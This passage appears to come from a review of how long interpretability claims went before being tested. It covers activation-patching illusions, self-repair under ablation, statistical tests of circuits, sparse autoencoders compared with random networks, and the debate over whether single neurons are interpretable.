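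Hase and colleagues list twelve studies, including one from 2019, that supported a claim about location by intervening there. Counting from 2019, researchers relied on this kind of evidence for about four years before anyone tested it in this way.

### Patching along a direction

A component's activations can hold several kinds of information at once, so researchers want to patch only one direction in them. In March 2023, Geiger and colleagues published distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output in the intended way. That November, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can change the output even if the model does not normally use it.

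They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit has no influence on the output, the second is always zero and the third carries the signal. Suppose x is 1 and the experimenter replaces the third unit's activation with its value from a run where x was 5. The output changes from 1 to 5, as it should.

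The experimenter can also patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The two runs differ in this direction only because of the first unit, but the patch spreads the difference over both. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same result as before, although neither of the first two units carries the signal when the network runs normally.

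Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model completes this example with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had traced how the model does this. Attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention step) in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers then copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 had no significant role.

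Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that MLP anyway, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
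| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that cannot affect the layer's output. The layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions do not affect the output. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the name-copying heads cannot read. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the patching effect in the MLP but hardly changed it in the residual stream.

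Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is probably their most informative control, because a layer with random weights has learned nothing about names.

Makelov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the puzzle about facts. ROME's edits closely resemble interventions along one direction, and these interventions had almost no effect once they removed the disconnected part. An edit may therefore work by opening a new path through a layer, whether or not the fact was stored there.

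Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (January 2024). They pointed out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The 46.7% figure can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about half. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal and that three patches of this strength would be enough to change the answer.

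In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may do nothing more general than produce the other answer. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the experiments on names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, but only if the remaining direction is left at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. The illusory direction then also gives 5, because only one direction in the hidden layer can affect the single output, and both directions reduce to it. The tiny network can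 therefore show how the illusion arises, but not whether the test detects it.

On GPT-2, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found a direction in the residual stream that changed about 70% of answers and one in the MLP that changed 4%, and they too concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about name position. Their main objection is to the word "illusion", because they think a patch that opens an unused path reveals something real about the network's geometry. That may be true, but the patch would still mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally picks a name.

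The lag here is eight months, or somewhat less if it ends with the blog post where the same three researchers first described the problem.

### Networks that compensate for damage

Patching along a direction can make an irrelevant component look important, and ablation can hide the importance of one that matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed the latter in *The Hydra Effect* (July 2023). They measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The first measure was how much the layer's own output added to the score of the model's preferred answer. The second was how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They used 15 of these other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

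For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the score of the preferred answer by less than the layer contributes to it. The drop should be at least as large as that contribution, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention step in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss, so a layer that adds 10 points to the score might seem to add only 3.

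Wang and colleagues had seen similar "backup" heads in GPT-2 small in November 2022. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components.

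McGrath and colleagues also suggest that more important components are more likely to have backups. They note that Leavitt and Morcos proposed in 2020 that ablation be a gold standard for evidence, more than two years before the first report of backup heads.

### Tests for whole circuits

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task, one of the best known, consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. They published it with tests of whether it behaves like the full model (faithfulness), whether it leaves out anything important (completeness) and whether it includes anything unnecessary (minimality), so the validation lag for these three criteria is zero. The results supported the circuit but also revealed gaps, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

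Chan and colleagues proposed a more general procedure, causal scrubbing, on the Alignment Forum in 2022. A researcher states which activations should be interchangeable if an explanation is right, then swaps those activations between inputs and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. If it doesn't, the explanation has missed something that affects the behaviour.

In October 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Three of these are strict:

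- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often, with the circuit ahead in 40% to 60% of cases.
- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. Since nobody knows in advance which connections are irrelevant, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing parts of those.

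The tests covered six circuits. Two were in networks that researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models. Among these, the induction circuit continues a sequence that has appeared before, the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code, and the greater-than circuit picks a plausible end year for an event.

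| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The greater-than and indirect-object circuits, the two that failed every test, are also the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller toy models. Removing about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, made little difference to how well the circuit matched the full model.

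These standards are very demanding, and a circuit that fails them can still be a useful approximation. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test found no difference or no connection, respectively, in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests would miss one.

Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones, a more useful comparison for most purposes. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random selection of the other connections. When the random selection could come from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

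The size of an ablation effect can depend heavily on the replacement activations, which is a problem for anyone who relies on damage alone. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from a similar prompt with key words changed did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing all the activations gives the model's ordinary run on the other prompt, while replacing only some creates a mixture that no prompt would produce, which may explain the result.

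The comparison with random circuits was published one year and eleven months after the indirect-object circuit, although the original tests of that circuit had already checked some of the same things.

### Is the code removing the right thing?

All of this assumes that an ablation removes the intended component. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026), Huang audited existing code for ablating single attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did not remove the intended head.

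Each layer of this model has 12 heads. The model places their outputs side by side, and then a matrix called the output projection mixes them into the numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Removing one head requires zeroing its section before the mixing. The code zeroed a section of the same size afterwards, when every number could already contain contributions from all 12 heads.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty and the corrected code were almost uncorrelated (0.057). The two lists of the five most important heads had none in common, as would happen 84% of the time with two random picks of five. Huang did not invent the error for the experiment, but does not show how many published results it affects.

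Accuracy was also a poor measure of an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Huang therefore used the log probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

With the corrected code, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average effect was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five. The layer-matched control matters because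 four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage could easily spread through the rest of the network.

The effect is real, but it may have little to do with copying. Ablating the same heads also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.273, two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). DistilGPT2, a smaller model, did show a clear difference (p = 0.001). Addition is a poor comparison task because neither model can do it, so there is no skill to damage. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the effect could come from the unfamiliar zeros.

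### What matched controls can establish

An ablation with matched controls can show that, for the prompts and type of replacement used, removing certain components harms a behaviour more than removing similar ones. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not establish that the behaviour has a unique location. Other components may also be able to produce it, and self-repair may make their ablation effects small.

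If ablating components disrupts a behaviour, that does not establish that they serve that behaviour in particular. *The Neuroscience Lens* compares this with cutting the power line to a factory, which stops production even though the line is not part of any manufacturing process. Ablating randomly chosen components as a control does not rule this out, because most of them do not provide such general support.

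The guide recommends a test from neuropsychology called double dissociation. A researcher would ablate the indirect-object circuit and the greater-than circuit in turn, and measure performance on both tasks each time. If ablating each circuit harms only that circuit's task, neither circuit is needed for every task. According to the guide, most circuit studies report only how an ablation affects the task being studied.

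Even a clean double dissociation would not show what the components compute. To find that out, researchers have to change specific features of the input, such as the order of the two names, and predict in advance how each component will respond.

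## Sparse autoencoders and single neurons: comparisons with random baselines

Researchers can say what a component computes only if it is simple enough to describe. Many neurons, the hidden units in a network's MLP layers, seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the image network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2023, two teams proposed studying a different kind of unit instead of neurons, which they found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One of the two papers already included a control with a randomised network, but reported its most awkward result in an appendix.

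### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. A space with 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so any further directions have to overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

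If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. An SAE is a small network that learns to do this from another network's activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, wrote theirs as

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

where x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the directions f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of the matrix M, each with length 1. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so every coefficient is either zero or positive. Researchers usually call each direction, together with its coefficient, a feature. Training minimises

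‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an activation is (3, 3). If the dictionary contains only the two axes, the coefficients are 3 and 3, which total 6. A single direction halfway between the axes needs a coefficient of only 4.24. If this combination is common, the SAE therefore lowers its penalty by devoting a direction to it. The formula does not depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards, so an SAE can pick up patterns that come from the text and have no role in the network.

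Cunningham and colleagues assumed that activations are built from unknown "ground truth network features", and they wanted a dictionary with a matching direction for each. A few weeks later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) were more careful and left open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

### The controls in the first papers

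Cunningham and colleagues used an automated score to measure how easy a direction is to interpret. GPT-4 read texts that activated the direction and wrote a short description. A language model then used the description to predict the direction's activation on other texts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A direction that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one it described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

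"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" compared SAE directions with random directions, with the individual coordinates of the activations, and with directions from two older methods, principal and independent component analysis. On average, the SAE directions scored much higher than the others in the early layers of a small language model. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had hardly any advantage.

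All these comparisons use the same trained network and change only the directions. They can show that SAE directions are easier to describe than others, but not that the network learned what the descriptions refer to.

Bricken and colleagues tested that. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and mostly analyzed an SAE with 4,096 features. One of the researchers rated features and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team then shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the transformer, which keeps the individual numbers but destroys the structure learned in training, and trained another SAE on the shuffled transformer.

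Many features of the shuffled network responded to a single word or word fragment, such as "span" or "file". Bricken and colleagues could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of words alone does.

In the appendix, however, they report that features from the shuffled network had a higher median automated score than those from the trained one. A feature that always responds to "span" is trivial to describe and predict, and the shuffled network had more features of this kind. Among the remaining features, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the shuffled network scored about as badly as ordinary polysemantic neurons.

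Another automated test did separate the two networks. Bricken and colleagues had a language model guess from each feature's description which words the feature would make more likely in the output. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one. This is a better test of whether a feature matters to the network, because the SAE is not trained on the network's output.

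Bricken and colleagues also checked some features by intervening on them. One is active mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text that activates the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They acknowledge that they picked this and a few other features because they were easy to analyse, so these results show that SAEs can find features the network uses, but not how often they do.

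### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In January 2025, fifteen months after the one-layer study, researchers tried the randomised-network control on much larger language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

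- the normal trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training started
- the trained model with a new random embedding every time a word appears, so that no word has a consistent representation

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They then gave the model passages with some words marked, and it had to judge from the description alone whether those words activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect accuracy.

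For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomly weighted versions overlapped. Only the score of the version with inconsistent embeddings fell to nearly 0.5. Standard measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. Among the smallest models, the trained versions scored more clearly above the random ones.

Heap and colleagues cite the one-layer study as a case in which automated scores separated trained from random networks, but its appendix reports otherwise for the median score. The misreading suggests that readers can easily miss a control when its result is in an appendix.

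An SAE can find interpretable features in a random network for the same reason that a probe can detect tense in one. The network's layers transform a given word in the same way every time, so the SAE can still find a direction for that word.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models, where most features responded to only one or a few words. So the trained models contained more abstract features, but the average description score could not detect them.

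Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why SAEs work so well on random networks. One is that language is already sparse and random layers preserve this. If the input is x = Dz, where z has only a few large entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

One possibility is that random layers keep the same sparse z and change only the directions. The other is that they make their inputs look sparser than they were. When Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network, SAEs compressed the output almost as well as when the input was sparse. They found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them.

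Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They mention a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more of the structure of chess games from a trained network than from a random one. In text, a single word is enough to produce a readable feature, but a word has no obvious counterpart in a chess position.

### A test with 3,200 known features

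Comparisons with random networks don't show whether an SAE finds the right directions, because nobody knows what those are in a real language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with random strengths. They trained four SAE designs on this data and gave each one the correct number of directions and the correct average number active at once.

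When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

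In real text, some concepts are far more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues gave the directions very unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong directions, as a rough calculation shows. In 100 dimensions, the best match among 3,200 random directions accounts for about an eighth of an arbitrary vector's squared length, so twenty well-chosen directions can account for most of it. When a dictionary is this large compared with the space, a high share of explained variance is weak evidence that the dictionary is correct.

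TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equally common directions could be recovered, even though the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it keeps exactly the k largest coefficients for every input, while BatchTopK, for instance, fixes only the average number kept per input across a batch. TopK also did best on another artificial dataset, in which features occur together more realistically.

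Researchers had tested SAEs on artificial data since at least December 2022, when Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described the approach in an interim report. Heap and colleagues repeated this kind of test and found that SAEs could recover the correct directions almost perfectly with the right sparsity penalty. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier tests typically used only about twice as many directions as dimensions, while dictionaries for real models often use 32 times as many or more. So a test with known answers existed before the main claims, but it was much easier than the problem researchers later applied SAEs to.

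### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where they compared normal SAEs with three versions in which some of the parts stayed random:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions f₁, f₂ and so on are random and never change. The SAE can only learn when to use each one.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
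- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide which inputs activate each feature are random. The SAE can still learn the activation thresholds and the directions.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had hardly moved.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and SAEs with 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability with automated descriptions, as other researchers had. For probing, they picked the feature that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. For editing, they changed features so that the model would, for example, place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

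They summarise the results by comparing normal SAEs with the best random version on each test. The normal SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability against 0.87 for the random version, 0.72 against 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on editing. They conclude from this that the random versions match fully trained SAEs.

The detailed results are less dramatic. These are for the BatchTopK design with 160 features active on average:

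| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No random version comes close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder does almost as well at probing but much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across the models, layers and designs compared here, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in the rest.

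The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests, because it can still learn a good deal about where the concepts are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within the range that any direction can reach, but a direction can be useful without reaching the concept. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, but even this limit allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a concept.

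How easy a feature is to describe depends mainly on which texts activate it, and both versions with a restricted decoder can still learn that activation pattern. The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant control for interpretability. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 finding that their SAE directions were easier to describe than random ones.

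The editing results from the other settings are hard to use. The score is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the random versions between 0.48 and 0.52. These similar scores mostly show that none of the versions could edit facts well.

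The most convincing result is for probing with a frozen decoder. Among 73,728 features, some will line up with a concept such as sentiment even if their directions are random, so a good probing score is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the network's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. SAEs have also had disappointing results on some practical tasks, but that is a separate argument against them.

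### Whether another run finds the same features

Paulo and Belrose reported in January 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. If SAE features are properties of the network, training a second SAE on the same network should find most of them again.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that makes this finding less damaging. The sets of features from different runs seem to cover similar regions of activation space, and the features that do not reappear contribute little to the reconstruction. Two SAEs may thus capture the same important part of the space but divide it into different features.

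Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). They paired the features one to one and counted only close matches. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. But reconstruction and several other standard scores were already near their final values with the smaller amounts of data. Automated description scores were sometimes higher with less data.

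They also prove that two SAEs will converge on the same features as the data grow, provided that training succeeds and only one dictionary fits the data best (a condition called identifiability). If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data will not make the SAEs agree. Researchers making a claim about a particular feature should therefore check that other training runs find it too.

In a related check in 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different starting points. The median correlation between a feature in one and its closest counterpart in the other was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The transformers had only one layer, and a correlation between activations is a looser standard than matching directions.

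Counted from September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues published their paper, the delays for the various claims about SAEs are:

| Claim | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| SAE directions are easier to describe than others in the same network | Random directions, in the same paper | None |
| Training put the features there | Shuffled weights, Bricken and colleagues | One month |
| Description scores show this in larger language models | Random weights, Heap and colleagues | One year and four months |
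| The SAE finds one definite set of features | Repeated runs, Paulo and Belrose | One year and four months |
| Good scores require learned directions | Frozen parts, Korznikov and colleagues | Two years and five months |

Each of these delays would be nine months longer if measured from the interim report of December 2022. Most of the delay here is adoption lag, since Bricken and colleagues had already shown that a random network could get high description scores.

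### The case against single neurons

SAEs would be less necessary if single neurons were interpretable. The evidence that they are not predates SAEs and is less consistent than the popularity of SAEs suggests. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in image networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. The random-rotation control that Bau, Zhou and colleagues published with Network Dissection in 2017 suggested that single neurons were more interpretable than random combinations.

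The best-known evidence for superposition came in 2020 from *Zoom In*, an essay on Inception v1 by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others. They described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored the feature in unrelated neurons to save space.

A year later, Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that neurons can also look simpler than they are. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT often had an obvious theme, but the theme changed when the researchers took the sentences from a different dataset. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have confidently misdescribed the neuron. The same happened with directions that combined several neurons, so the problem can affect SAE features too.

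Some researchers tried to build networks with more readable neurons. Anthropic's SoLU replaces the function that computes each neuron's activation. With SoLU, a person could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. But SoLU may also have made the remaining features harder to find. The median score for neurons in the one-layer study was 0, and by 2023 many researchers had moved on to SAEs.

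### Neurons re-examined in 2026

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier circuit studies had compared SAEs with the wrong baseline. Those studies had used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output to represent neurons. The layer first computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them into the output that it adds to the residual stream.

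This matters because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. The individual numbers in the output have no such role, because rotating the whole output space and adjusting the weights of the other layers to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged. So there was never much reason to expect each of those numbers to mean anything on its own.

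Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model sees "The parents", for example, and has to prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top ones and replaced all the others with their average activations. They measured faithfulness as

(preference with the circuit − preference with everything ablated) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything ablated)

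which is 1 if the circuit preserves the whole effect. Circuits made from neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from the layer's outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made from SAE features. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues estimated influence with a newer method. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and SAE features did no better.

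This removes one argument for SAEs, since finding a small circuit doesn't require them. The 200 neurons may still be hard to interpret, because a neuron can be essential for choosing a verb and also do several unrelated things. The criticism also doesn't apply to Bricken and colleagues, who had compared their features with actual neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, goes much further. In it, Cammarata withdraws the standard reading of the 2020 car circuit. Cammarata now thinks that nothing later in the network uses the combination of dog neurons to recover the car, so the network was not storing the car there. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Researchers had cited the car circuit for about six years before Cammarata, who helped find it, published this correction.

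The essay also reports preliminary audits of a current language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. On this view, many neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

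It is hard to say what would count against this explanation, because someone who expects a neuron's meanings to be related can usually find a connection. The 90% figure therefore needs a comparison in which raters judge neurons and random directions by the same rules, without knowing which is which. Cammarata says the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

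The companion paper from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, relies less on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts, with 95% accuracy. The paper also includes random-direction baselines, so for neurons the claim and this kind of control were published together.

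The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because Heap and colleagues got similar description scores from trained and random networks. A more demanding test replaced a neuron's activations with those predicted from its description. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. A description that only captured a superficial pattern in the text would be unlikely to repair that much.

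Eighteen days later, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the ablation test to 23 models. The pseudonymous researchers kept the permitted increase in prediction error at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in every family of dense models, meaning those that use all their MLP blocks for every token:

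| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% of neurons leaves out one MLP block that the model uses for every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, although 12% would be enough if the rule ranked all of them together.

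In two other mixture-of-experts models, each neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few different words, largely because the model had sorted the tokens before they reached the neuron. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, and warns that the result may differ there.

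These numbers make it harder to believe that anyone could understand a large model by reading its neurons one by one. They don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one function, because a model could use 286,000 perfectly readable neurons for a single word. They also don't conflict with the finding by Arora and colleagues, whose 200 neurons only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb. Goodfire and inneratom-ai also used zero ablation, which may inflate the counts compared with Arora and colleagues' mean ablation.

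Much of the disagreement with the 2023 results comes from how the studies treat weak activations. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons across their whole range, because a polysemantic neuron often looks simple if you look only at its strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the strongest few per cent, which they show account for most of the effect on the model. Cammarata's estimate of the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97% when only strong activations are counted. The models are also very different. The layer in the 2023 study has only 512 neurons, so each one is much more likely to serve several functions.

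So researchers can no longer justify SAEs by assuming that neurons are unreadable. But readable neurons would not refute superposition, because a network could still store more concepts in weak activations or in combinations of neurons. Nobody has yet published a blind rating of neurons, SAE features and random directions in the same large model, over the full range of activations. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

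## Methods that describe activations in words

Neurons and SAE features become useful only once someone has worked out what each one responds to. Since 2024, researchers have tried to skip that step by giving an activation to a language model and having it describe what the activation contains. The output is plain English, so anyone can read it. But language models can write a plausible description of almost anything, and readers can't tell from the wording how much of the description came from the activation.

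### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

In January 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues published Patchscopes, which copies an activation from one run of a model into a second run on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the model continue the text. The method needs no training. That December, Pan and colleagues published LatentQA, which trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations with a known instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, so the right answers are known. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, add other training tasks, including predicting the words around the activation.

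Researchers tested the early methods on simple facts. For example, the model processes a text about the United States, and the reader (the model that interprets its activations) has to name the country's currency. An answer that contains "dollar" counts as correct.

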